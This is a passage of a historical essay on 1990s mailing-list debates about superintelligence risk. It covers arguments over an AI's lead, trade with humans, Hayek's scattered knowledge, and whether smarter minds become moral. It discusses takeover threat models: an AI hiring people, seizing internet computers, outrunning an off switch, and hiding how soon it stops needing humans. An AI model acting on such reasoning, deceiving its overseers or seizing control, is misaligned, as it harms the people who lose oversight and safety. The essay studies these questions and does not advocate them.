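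Clemmensen (10 September 1996) quoted all this and conceded that it might be plausible, but he thought his own scenario was more likely. As in his April essay, he expected the first SI to be a person and a computer working together, and wrote, "I don't see an AI as the likely SI." He thought the pair would quickly become more intelligent because the person would probably be an experimenter trying to create an SI. Sandberg's lesser minds were presumably computers working alone.

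This answer is better than it looks, because if half of the system is a person, it starts at the human level and nobody can watch it pass through the level of a dog first. But the answer doesn't explain why there would be only one such partnership. Other experimenters would have similar workstations, and the first could shut them out only by improving very quickly. Sandberg had already made an exception for that case, since he expected people to learn about the dangers in time "unless the growth is very fast and uncontrolled".

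Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and Clemmensen agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggests. None of them disputed that an AI with a huge lead could do as it liked, and they argued mainly about whether there would be such a lead. That depends on both how early the leader starts and how fast it improves. If two projects start six months apart and double their ability at the same steady rate, the leader is about 19 percent ahead when doubling takes two years, but some 67 million times as capable when it takes a week. Sharing the leader's discoveries would narrow either gap, but the second project would have to get them within weeks.

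Only Bostrom's point about common values is independent of the size of the lead, and it received much less attention in the later debates.

### The discussion of Vinge in 1998

Hanson returned to the question of speed in September 1998, when he organized a discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity, partly on the list and partly in longer written comments. Most of it was about how fast change would come and whether anyone could predict what would follow. Danger came up mainly when someone asked whether a small group or a single machine could dominate everyone else.

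Sandberg argued that for one technology to dominate, nothing else could be able to stop it, including simple measures like hiding and infiltration. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, and able to detect attempts to do so. The owner would also have to be clearly willing to use it, even against irrational counterattacks by desperate people. Sandberg observed that the United States could not stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons even though it was once the only country that had them. He thought the first owner of a superintelligence would probably be unable to stop rivals either, because there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and prototypes. He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything, since it would have to hire some of the specialists it needed from outside.

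The nuclear example is only partly convincing. The American bomb did not design better bombs, and an SI might be much better than a government at finding hidden laboratories. But Sandberg's conditions are useful because they show that a leader who can't detect its rivals, or who hesitates to attack them, may not stay ahead for long.

More had moved much closer to Hanson's view since their exchange in 1996. He now expected superintelligences to become part of a broader economic and social system. To change the world drastically, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

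Bostrom suspected there might not be several independent, competing agents after the singularity. Yudkowsky, then the strongest advocate of the singularity on the list, expected the final stage of self-improvement to take perhaps a fraction of a second. He doubted that game theory would still apply afterwards, since there might be only one agent left. In that case neither deterrence nor trade would work, because both need at least two parties. Yudkowsky did not yet offer this as a reason to stop.

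### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

Ten years later Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI, and he and Hanson argued about it for weeks in a series of blog posts. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It plans to improve them in secret, using each new version to build the next, until its costs are low enough for it to emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

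The closest thing to a real UberTool Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 he proposed using computers to create tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have understood a coming technology so well, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had traveled through time to see a modern computer. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

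Yudkowsky replied that something had taken over the world before, and asked how Engelbart differed from those cases. He meant cases such as the rise of human brains, not farming or industry. His own explanation was partly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. An AI that improves its own design changes the designer, while Engelbart's tools only made the same engineers more productive.

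That is a good reason not to rely much on Engelbart. He was also only one man, and he never said that his team would take over the world. But it doesn't answer the point about small insights. A machine that is excellent at redesigning itself may still need a lot of knowledge that is scattered among people and other machines. If so, it will have to trade for that knowledge, copy it or wait for it.

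The most useful part of these early exchanges is Hanson's list of factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when past wins bring resources for further wins, when a few crucial design choices matter more than many small ones, and when whoever seizes a resource first can easily defend it. It tends to be smaller when competitors need supplies from one another, when information leaks, and when shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry gave their pioneers much smaller advantages. He thought these advantages were smaller mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

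Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added several, including the possibility that one AI could take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. So they largely agreed about what produces a lead but expected leads of very different sizes. Yudkowsky focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage, and Hanson did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

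Hanson and Yudkowsky also repeated the disagreement between Hanson and More in 1996. Hanson at first called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe what a mind ultimately wants and does. A mind more powerful than any other might be perfectly friendly, he argued, if it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson changed his wording, but his practical advice was still about competition. He thought anyone who feared a dominant winner should promote whatever keeps competitors close together.

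### Hanson and More on the singularity since then

Hanson has kept both of his main claims from 1996, that law matters more than values and that one AI is unlikely to get far ahead. The notes to Hanson and Hanania's podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* list a 2009 article of his called "Prefer Law to Values", a title that also sums up his reply to More. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he again rejected the theory that AI will arrive very quickly and in a very concentrated way. He also thought it was too early to put a lot of effort into the risk, because people would understand the problem better later. Whether that is sound advice or very bad advice depends on whether the lesser minds come first, as Sandberg expected.

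In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson called the most likely future "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply many AIs, and monitor and test them in detail because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage. He has also argued that one project could take over only if its advance came in one big lump, improved nearly every kind of ability, and stayed secret inside the project for a long time, and that each of these is rare by itself.

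The AIs Hanson described to More in 1996 owned property and obeyed the law to protect their own interests, whereas in the 2023 essay the law acts mainly on the companies that supply the AIs. Liability gives a company a good reason to test its products, but it gives an AI no reason of its own to behave if it escapes the company's control.

Hanson also expects fast growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by someone who remained worried, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade. After that it may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. With a doubling time of three months, a project six months behind the leader would have a quarter of its ability. An alliance of rivals could still seriously threaten such a leader, but the leader would be much harder to police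 than a company is today.

In 2025 More returned to the subject on his website, publishing "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August. The June essay largely repeated his 1998 argument. He wrote that firms take a long time to reorganize around a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers, and that regulation and public distrust slow the process further. He still expected a surge, and still doubted that human-level AI would lead immediately to superintelligence.

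In August, More treated the intelligence explosion as an open question. A reader's comment on his essay from that month quotes him asking whether to expect one, and whether people could keep accelerating change without it. Another reader objected that productivity growth had slowed since 1950. Someone, apparently More, replied that there was indeed no trend towards faster growth and so far no sign of one from AI, but that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend. If they are right, past growth figures can't be used to rule out an intelligence explosion.

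Philosophers and AI researchers were still divided on the point. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that defenders of a rapid intelligence explosion had not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, expected in *The Problem* that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. One of their examples was Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is good evidence that machines can pass through the human range very quickly, which counts against Sandberg's hope of a long apprenticeship among lesser minds. It is weaker evidence against Hanson, because an AI can be far ahead of people without being far ahead of other AIs.

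### Property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, revived the part of the 1996 reply that Hanson's later essay leaves out. They proposed that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Without such rights, they argued, people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. With rights, the two sides can make many small trades that benefit both, and a side that attacked would lose all future trades.

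In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Assadi argued that AIs with property would come to rely on the property system. They would not kill people or steal from them, because that would undermine a system extremely valuable to the AIs themselves. An AI might also worry that if the strong can rob people for being obsolete, they can rob it too when a better model comes along.

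This fills a gap in Hanson's posts by giving AI police a selfish reason to protect people. It works only if robbing people would endanger everyone else's property. Slave societies protected the property of free citizens for centuries while treating other people as property. AIs might likewise agree on a rule that protected the property of all AIs but not that of people, and trust each other to keep it.

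Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, made a related objection to Hanson. He questioned whether the legal and social incentives that now protect people from violence would still be strong enough once AIs had most of the hard power. It would be enough for the AIs to be able to change the law together and to gain by doing so, even if no single AI were far ahead of the others, and even without the inherited dislike of people in Bostrom's slow scenario.

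## The reply that a superintelligence would need people

Hanson relied on laws and rival AIs to restrain a machine that might gain by attacking people. Eric Watt Forste doubted that a superintelligence would gain anything from such an attack. He argued that living, free people are so useful that it would work with them for selfish reasons.

Forste first used the argument about human rulers. In August 1996 James Daugherty warned the list that the Pentagon and the CIA would get every new technology first, and were likely to use brain implants to make docile slaves. In *Politics vs. Extropianism*, Forste (1996) accepted the conspiracy for the sake of argument, but replied that the conspirators would do better by leaving people free, because free societies produce far more than slave societies. He argued that research on "a million different fronts at once" was more likely than enslaving the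 planet to make them rich and immortal.

Many rulers have enslaved people anyway. Some preferred a large share of a small total, and some feared what free people would do to them. A superintelligence with no interest in status and no fear of revolt might fit Forste's argument better than a general does.

### People as a source of answers

Ten days later Forste applied the argument to machines in a post called "The SI That Ate Chicago". Clemmensen (31 August 1996) quoted the main passage in his reply. Forste wrote that humanity contains a significant amount of computing power. He argued that a superintelligence would solve more problems if it cooperated with human researchers "than if it eats them", just as most people look something up on the web before they try to work it out from scratch.

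This argument gives a superintelligence a reason to keep the people who know something it doesn't, but much less reason to keep everyone else. Forste's next argument was broader.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The argument came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody has all the knowledge a planning board would need. Each person has some of it, and the pieces are incomplete and often contradict each other. If one mind knew what everybody wanted and all the means available, finding the best use of those means would be a problem of pure logic.

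Much of this knowledge is not scientific. Someone knows that a particular machine is idle, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when supplies fail. A shipper makes his living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. The board could ask for statistics, but statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The figures may also arrive too late to use.

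Hayek thought that prices solve the problem. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, so users economize and producers of substitutes make more. Hardly any of them need to know what happened, because all that matters to them is that tin has become scarcer, and they can learn that from the price. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result.

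Forste (3 September 1996) thought that the information was held in human brains, so even a superintelligence could get all of it out in a useful form only by trading in the market or, possibly, by "uplifting" everybody, which meant raising their intelligence. He hoped it would uplift the transhumanists who consented and trade with the other, "more conservative" human beings.

Forste wrote that people could also act for a superintelligence, which by itself "can only compute". To do anything else, it would have to build a vast network of sensors and motors. It could save itself the trouble by using the five billion human beings, whom Forste called "sophisticated supercomputers", with eyes and hands already attached.

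Forste told anyone seriously worried about the danger to study two of Hayek's later works, *The Constitution of Liberty* and *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, and work out how a superintelligence would refute them. Forste thought it better to find any flaws in Hayek's arguments before building the superintelligence.

More computing power would not be enough to refute Hayek. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism persists, separates two obstacles to planning. The planner has to calculate the plan before the data go out of date, and has to get true data about what people want and what things cost them. A very intelligent machine might overcome the first obstacle but not the second, because people reveal this information only when they have to choose with limited money, and they don't know some of it themselves until then.

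That defends Hayek against a planner who is trying to give people what they want. Clemmensen's SI had no such aim. It needed to know where the tin was, but not how much anybody would pay for it. Much of the knowledge in a market is about serving other people, and it becomes worthless if there are none to serve. This is probably the flaw that Forste was asking for. The rest is knowledge about means, such as the idle machine, and the SI would need people for that only until it had sensors of its own.

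As long as a superintelligence depended on the market, Hayek's argument about prices would give it a reason not to steal. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which summarizes the argument, includes competition and property rights among the conditions for prices to work. People who expect theft hide what they have, which makes prices a much worse guide to what exists.

### A mind with many projects

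Forste's last argument answered Bostrom, who had imagined a malicious machine that manipulates a whole society. Forste (3 September 1996) accepted that a superintelligence whose main project was to destroy civilization could succeed, but he doubted that it would keep that project for long, because it would get in the way of many other projects that could use civilization's help. He compared the urge to destroy civilization to human bloodlust, which the desires for sex, money and "power-by-consent" usually dampen. This effect is weaker in violent societies, but he suspected that superintelligence would strengthen it.

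Forste thought a superintelligence with enough ambition might even get bored unless it had many unrelated projects going at once, as many of the brightest people seem to. He didn't think people would have much to fear from such a mind, but he added, "Perhaps I'm being an ostrich about this", and asked for solid counterarguments.

Clemmensen (4 September 1996) gave him one the next day, his case of the SI that wants as much computing capacity as it can get. He did not explain why this defeats the damping, but the reason is that hatred of people competes with an SI's other projects, whereas a wish for more computers may serve all of them. If the SI has a hundred projects and each would go better with more matter and energy, having many projects only makes it want more of both.

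Forste does not seem to have been persuaded. In an exchange about whether to give AIs ethics instead of emotions, Forste (31 December 1996) wrote that he was "not all that worried about malevolent superintelligences" and had nothing to add to his August post. But Clemmensen's superintelligence was not malevolent, and the August post had addressed only how useful people would be to it.

### Useful for a few weeks

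Clemmensen agreed that people would be useful to an SI at first. He thought that the usefulness would run out very quickly, and his posts of that week describe how:

1. **The SI hires people.** A list member (29 August 1996) had asked what humans could possibly produce for AIs. "More intelligence", Clemmensen (30 August 1996) answered, because somebody would have to make and connect the extra computers. The SI would contract for services by letter or telephone, as people do with each other, and would have no difficulty arranging bank accounts and valid credit card numbers.
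2. **It builds its own tools.** It would design automated tools and have them built in the same way within days or weeks. After that, usefulness would no longer be a reason to preserve humanity.
3. **It stops asking questions.** Clemmensen (31 August 1996) expected the SI to reach a point where it could work out knowledge from first principles faster than it could get the same knowledge from a person.
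4. **It copies the rest.** The SI could offer to host an upload of anyone who wanted one. Once enough people had accepted, the knowledge that only "meat" humans had would not be very attractive.

Clemmensen (4 September 1996) replied that using the five billion pairs of hands would take contracts and management, and that nanotechnology, or even a set of general-purpose robots, would soon be more efficient. He still expected the whole process to take only weeks.

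The third step does not really answer Hayek, because reasoning from first principles can't reveal which steamer is half empty this week; someone has to look. Clemmensen's better answer was that the SI would soon have plenty of sensors, and could ask uploads about whatever it couldn't see.

His "weeks" also depended on the SI improving itself very fast. Hanson (22 September 1996) asked why an SI should understand itself any better than people understand themselves, and added that even if it did, the understanding might not lead to much improvement. Clemmensen (23 September 1996) replied that people do not understand the basics of human cognition but do understand computers, because they design and build them, so an SI that was partly a computer could do the same. Today's AI systems fit this contrast badly, because their makers understand the hardware well but only partly understand the trained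 network running on it. The makers still keep improving the networks, so Hanson's question now looks less damaging than it did.

### When trade protects the weaker side

Forste's argument rests on what economists call comparative advantage. Someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading, because an hour spent on one job is an hour not spent on another.

Suppose that in one hour an SI can produce either 100 research results or 10 repairs, while a person can produce either 1 result or 1 repair. The SI is better at both, but it gives up 10 results for each repair it makes, while a person gives up only 1. If the SI gives ten people 4 results each to do ten repairs, it gives away 40 results but frees an hour in which it can produce 100, so it gains 60. Each person gets 4 results for an hour that would otherwise have produced 1. Forste is right about this world, since the SI would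 lose 60 results an hour by killing the ten people.

If the superintelligence now builds robots that do a repair for half a result, it will stop hiring people, as Clemmensen predicted, because nobody will work for less than the 1 result they can produce by themselves. The people lose their customer, but they can still trade with each other, and so far the superintelligence has no reason to harm them.

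The danger is that the SI could have a better use for the land and power that people live on. In the world without robots, suppose the land and power supporting the ten people could run another copy of the SI for half of every hour. The copy would produce 50 results, fewer than the 60 that the SI gains from trade, so the SI does better by leaving the people where they are. Then it finds a way to run copies on half the power. The same land and power now support a copy for the full hour, which produces 100 results, so the SI gains more by taking them than by trading, unless the fight would lose it more than 40 results. Neither the people's skill at repairs nor the SI's goals have changed. If the SI also has the robots, it gains nothing from trade, and almost any use for the land is reason enough to take it.

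Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, worked through a similar example with two countries that make hot dogs and buns, and accepted that both gain from trade. The arithmetic assumes, he objected, that everyone's labor simply goes on existing. It did not keep horses out of the glue factory once there were cars, because a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. Nor did it save the land of the Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. (Europeans did trade with them heavily, in furs for example, and took the land as well.)

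### Another niche, or a good upbringing

Anders Sandberg offered two other reasons for hope. One was that machines would prefer to live in space and would trade with Earth from there. Sandberg (26 August 1996) also suggested that people might become parts of larger organisms, half biological and half artificial, and contribute optimism, irrational behavior, pattern recognition and "the ability to scratch well". He compared this to the way simple cells long ago became organelles inside more complex ones.

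The organelle comparison depends on need, as Forste's argument does, because organelles survive only because the cell can't do without them. The idea of separate niches doesn't depend on need, which makes it more interesting. Max More objected that people and machines would share the same space for a while first. Yudkowsky's essay contains a more serious objection, which answers people who now say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Superintelligences that wanted all the Sun's energy would surround it with collectors. If they left a hole to let sunlight reach Earth, they would lose only about 0.000000045 percent of that energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay unless he wants to.

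Sandberg's second hope (27 August 1996) was that an AI brought up like a child, as in David Brin's story "Lungfish", would acquire human values on the way, since he thought values might be hard to code. He thought an AI living on the internet might come to identify with the struggle against net censorship or against Microsoft. But children are born ready to pick up their family's values. A kitten that grows up in the same house does not come to share them, and Sandberg did not explain how an AI would get the readiness that children have.

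### Peter McCluskey and the off switch

The question of how long an SI would depend on people came up again in August 1998, in the threads "5,000,000,000 transhumans?" and "5,000,000 transhumans". A member who signed himself den Otter thought that the first people to become SIs would have no rational reason to share their power. More (9 August 1998) quoted a passage in which den Otter conceded that businessmen need others to make and buy their products, and that dictators need people to keep the country running. But he thought "godhood" was fundamentally different. He also thought an SI would be safest as the only intelligent being in the universe.

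McCluskey (14 August 1998) predicted that the first superintelligence (SI) would think more slowly than the best humans, because people would build one as soon as they knew how, without waiting for computers that could run it at high speed. Damien Sullivan (17 August 1998) similarly expected silicon's extra speed to be used to imitate the brain with fewer processors. McCluskey added that attempting world conquest is very risky because it unites billions of minds against the conqueror, and that the SI could not quickly rule out the existence of other civilizations that might want to exterminate malevolent SIs.

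Den Otter answered that nanotechnology would let a superintelligence make all kinds of tools without outside help, and Polymorph (1998), in *5,000,000 transhumans*, expected it to build with robots of its own. McCluskey (20 August 1998) did not think the first AI would have such tools or robots. He suspected that its control over "non-digital processes will be rather limited", and expected people to create a variety of AIs before any of them had such powerful tools. Until then, he wrote, people could turn off the power to the world's computers. And if a superintelligence feared rivals, he couldn't see why destroying much of civilization would be easier than sabotaging some key equipment in a few laboratories.

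The last point is a good answer to the worry that an SI would kill out of fear, but not to the worry that it would want the matter people are made of. Some of McCluskey's evidence is also out of date. He wrote that computers were much slower than humans even at simple problems like Go, but computers have long since beaten humans at it. The bigger problem with his argument is that an SI can pay to get things done outside computers, as Clemmensen had pointed out two years earlier. Billions of people will not unite against an employer if they don't know what it is planning.

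### The argument from trade in 2025 and 2026

People still make Forste's argument, though they usually start from comparative advantage and leave Hayek out. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote about the list's archive in 2023, uses it to argue that human labor will keep some value. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post about his case, replied that if AIs can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, people have a comparative advantage only in theory. The commenter argued that it would make more sense to get rid of people and use the resources that sustained them to produce more AI labor.

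The most developed version of this reply is *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2025, revised June 2026), by an economist at the University of Mississippi. Thompson imagines an SI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own, then removes people's protections one by one. If governments can punish the SI, it buys the zinc. If they can't, but people can move to a rival SI's territory, it takes less so that they will stay. If it has no rivals, it taxes people instead of taking everything, because those who lose everything stop producing. Even if it has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need, and then it has to pay in advance for the rest. The worst outcome therefore requires a shortsighted SI that people can neither punish nor escape.

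The case of an SI without rivals comes down to one inequality. Let S be what the SI gets by taking everything at once, T what it gets in each period by taxing, and s what it can get in each later period if it has taken everything. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much it values the next period compared with this one. The SI taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the SI taxes whenever δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an SI to be patient enough to tax, since it has no natural lifespan. He warns that making AIs shortsighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire.

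Thompson's result depends on s being small. He assumes that a thief is left with whatever discouraged people still produce. If the SI can replace them with its own mines and get 50 in each later period, δ would have to be at least 1.2 to deter theft, which is impossible, so the SI takes everything however patient it is. Patience may even make theft more likely, because a patient SI is more willing to invest in the mines. In a footnote, Thompson argues from comparative advantage that people would remain worth keeping, since the SI could leave zinc to them and use its own time for interstellar engineering. The model therefore has the same weakness as Forste's argument. Its conclusion is also less reassuring, since Thompson accepts that the SI might be a "rational slave-owner".

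Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), came to much the same view as Clemmensen. An AI that still needed human labor could pay individuals or companies to do things for it, and any deal it made with people would probably last only until it could take over.

People can anticipate this too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the situation as a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If fighting would leave the AI worse off, trust and cooperation can be stable. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is conflict, because people expect betrayal and act first. A superintelligence that needed people for only a few weeks would therefore be in most danger during those weeks, and would have a strong reason to hide how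 soon it would stop needing them.

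## The reply that smarter minds would be more moral

A superintelligence that no longer needed people might still spare them because it thought it should. Clemmensen hoped for this in 1996 but gave no argument for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest argument on the list between 1998 and 2000, starting in his teens. He thought that minds far enough above the human level would see what is objectively right, and that their builders should therefore have them look for the truth about morality rather than give them human values to guard.

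It is an odd reply to a warning, because Yudkowsky did not think that what is right had to include the survival of humanity.

### Yudkowsky's theory

Yudkowsky (11 January 1999) called his theory "Externalism" and gave it three rules. The first is that morality exists independently of any observer, so what one should do now is a question of fact, like the mass of a particle. The second is that nobody knows what this morality requires, and anyone who talks about it is guessing. The third is that human instincts have no influence on it, so it is probably as strange as quantum physics.

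Den Otter asked Yudkowsky whether he thought superior intelligence meant superior morality, and Yudkowsky (13 March 2000) said no. He claimed that at some level of intelligence, higher than any modern human has reached, a mind can see "the objectively correct moral decisions", not that power makes right. He thought that he and den Otter would both accept such a mind's reasoning if they were smart enough. He also thought that human moral reasoning depends on who is doing it, because natural selection worked mainly on individuals, and that an AI need not have that bias, since its designers could build it without a self for its goals to revolve around.

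The theory is attractive because people once approved of human sacrifice, and if they were wrong about that, people are probably wrong about other things now. A machine that enforced the morality of 1998 forever would preserve those mistakes. Bostrom had pointed out that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it was no surprise if they reflected human concerns. Yudkowsky replied on 4 December 1998 that someone five hundred years earlier could have defended a flat Earth the same way, since "real" and "true" are also words in a human language.

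Yudkowsky had a rule for AI builders, which he called the Prime Directive of AI: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky (12 September 1998) thought this was a terrible excuse for adding "coercions", his word for goals that programmers impose without reasons the AI could find for itself. Michael Lorrey then suggested telling the AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, because it would discover that the choices that served it best were also the least harmful to others. This was very much in keeping with Extropian thinking, but Yudkowsky (14 September 1998) called it "exactly wrong", saying that Lorrey was putting his own moral prejudices into the machine, "however wonderfully capitalistic" they might be.

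### No promise to humanity

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 post that appears to be his, the writer no longer thought that superintelligences would erase people only if people threatened them, because "simple efficiency" might be reason enough. This comes close to Clemmensen's warning about side effects, but the writer was prepared to accept that outcome, along with a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race.

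J. R. Molloy argued that a sane AI would threaten humanity more than an insane one, because human cultures are insane. Yudkowsky answered (26 January 1999) that if things were really that bad, he would side with the AIs. He doubted that they were, since people had got a few things right and a sane AI would have at least those in common with them. In March 2000 he agreed with den Otter that it was a coin flip whether an AI would be nice or wipe everybody out, because nobody knew whether advanced minds acquire motives of their own or keep the ones they started with.

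This would not have reassured members who, like More and Voss, had objected in 1996 to being replaced. Yudkowsky was willing to see humanity give way to the objective good, much as Stephen de Vries had been willing to see it give way to the "life force".

### The exchange of December 1998

Bostrom (4 December 1998) argued that people know something about objective morality, since everybody on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If it was also good for people now alive to survive the singularity, he said, builders had to take that into account. Yudkowsky replied that if their survival really was good, the superintelligences would see that for themselves. He said there would be "a REAL problem" if the superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

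Bostrom did not think being superintelligent implied being moral. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he could not see why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognize what is good and what is bad, but whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was "a different question" that depended on how moral it was to begin with. He therefore thought builders should give superintelligences strong moral drives, preferably tied to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

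Yudkowsky (6 December 1998) quoted this and called it "exactly the wrong answer", because the builders might make a mistake. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and said that an overly rigid definition might leave people living for billions of years, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their own boredom, "endlessly screaming", and that he would prefer a quick death.

More generally, he worried that if a mind protects its original values, its builders' errors might reinforce each other as it grows more powerful, whereas a mind that is looking for the truth can correct them. He put the chance that coercions could bring people to "paradise" rather than extermination at 1 percent. He thought success was another hundred times less likely because people who enhanced their own intelligence would then need the same coercions.

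Bostrom had also written that people would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to them and let them upload their minds, whether or not doing so was moral. Yudkowsky answered that it would be wrong. He considered it as bad as torturing small children to death, and even more certain to be evil.

Bostrom (7 December 1998) still held that people should first define a moral system that placed a great value on their own survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence "a strong desire to live by this moral system". It would be intelligent enough to understand how they meant the system to apply. He answered the question of what would happen if they got it wrong with "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought they could reduce the risk with safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision.

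Bostrom thought people should put a premium on human survival because they wanted to survive, even if doing so were slightly immoral, and he would not vote to engineer "our own martyrdom". He also recommended this premium to Yudkowsky as moral insurance. He argued that the universe has enough resources to keep a few inefficient humans, and that if human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

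Yudkowsky's post was right about the danger of badly specified values, but that danger is a reason to fear mistakes and doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings morality. His own plan carried the same risk, since programmers could also make mistakes in specifying "seek the correct answers". Bostrom relied heavily on the machine understanding what its makers meant. But by his own distinction, this understanding would not make the machine care about what they meant, so they would have to build in that desire too.

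### "Posthuman mind control"

The argument resumed in February 1999 over a transhumanist FAQ that proposed building a moral code into superhuman minds. Billy Brown, a list member, objected that this was mind control and could not work forever on minds able to rewrite themselves. Bostrom (23 February 1999) answered the charge of mind control by comparing the builders to responsible parents, who shape their children's values even though nobody may forcibly reshape an adult. He argued that choosing a superintelligence's values is more like choosing which child to have, because no person exists yet whose rights the choice could violate.

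Bostrom replied to the charge that it would not work by saying that a being with a fundamental value, by definition, "doesn't want to change it", so the being would not look for a way around that value. The unsigned poster of 1996 had made the same point about machines that loved people, and Bostrom applied it to fundamental values in general. Bostrom (24 February 1999) told Brown that the machine could even be free to alter its values, because it would have no wish to.

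Yudkowsky (23 February 1999) offered himself as a counterexample. He said he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because it was an artifact of evolution and so unlikely to match the right thing to do. On 28 February he wrote that his fundamental values had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom (1 March 1999) suspected that such professed values are often a person's official policy rather than what really drives them, since few people would suffer torment and death for them. He also thought that "do what is right" came close to "do what is the best thing to do", which has no content. Yudkowsky (2 March 1999) replied, reasonably, that he would give up on the singularity if he came to think it wrong, so doing right was a separate, higher goal.

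Brown also worried that an AI's values might drift. An AI told that harming humans is wrong might extend the rule to all living things, conclude that killing cows is as bad as killing people, and blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom (25 February 1999) thought the builders could avoid this by making the superintelligence want to interpret its values as the builders had intended. Brown then asked what would happen when it decided to improve its own goals. Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?"

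The hardest question in the thread for Yudkowsky to answer is what standard a machine would use to change its values. If the standard is one of its present values, the change will serve those values. If the standard is objective morality, the machine must already want to live up to that morality. But Bostrom's argument depends on a definition. He was tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference one would not want to change, and that definition doesn't establish whether real machines will have such preferences. Yudkowsky asserted that no part of a mind is both unchanging and always first in priority.

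Yudkowsky (25 February 1999) also denied that a superintelligence needed goals at all, calling goal systems "non-essential artifacts" of human minds. He thought an AI's choices would follow from its knowledge and its rules of thumb, so they would shift as it learned, if only slightly. Bostrom (27 February 1999) replied that intelligent behavior means purposeful action, and purposes are goals. His example was a shrewd military commander who feels no emotion but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

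Bostrom and Yudkowsky were partly arguing about the word "goal". If a goal is whatever outcome a mind's actions tend to bring about, then any effective agent has goals, as Bostrom thought. But those goals need not sit in a separate list that a programmer can write and then protect, and Yudkowsky was mainly attacking the idea that they do. His version is no more reassuring, because if learning keeps changing what the machine chooses, people have even less idea what it will choose in the end.

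Bostrom (24 February 1999) also proposed a compromise in which superintelligences would start with respect for human rights as a fundamental value. Once they were intelligent enough to avoid stupid mistakes, they would be free to think about morality and change their own motives. If there were an objective morality, they would discover it and replace the defaults. Yudkowsky (24 February 1999) said he could be happy with this as the outcome of the debate, but he would rather explain a goal's benefits to the AI than impose the goal. He also feared that conflicts between imposed and discovered goals might drive the machine insane.

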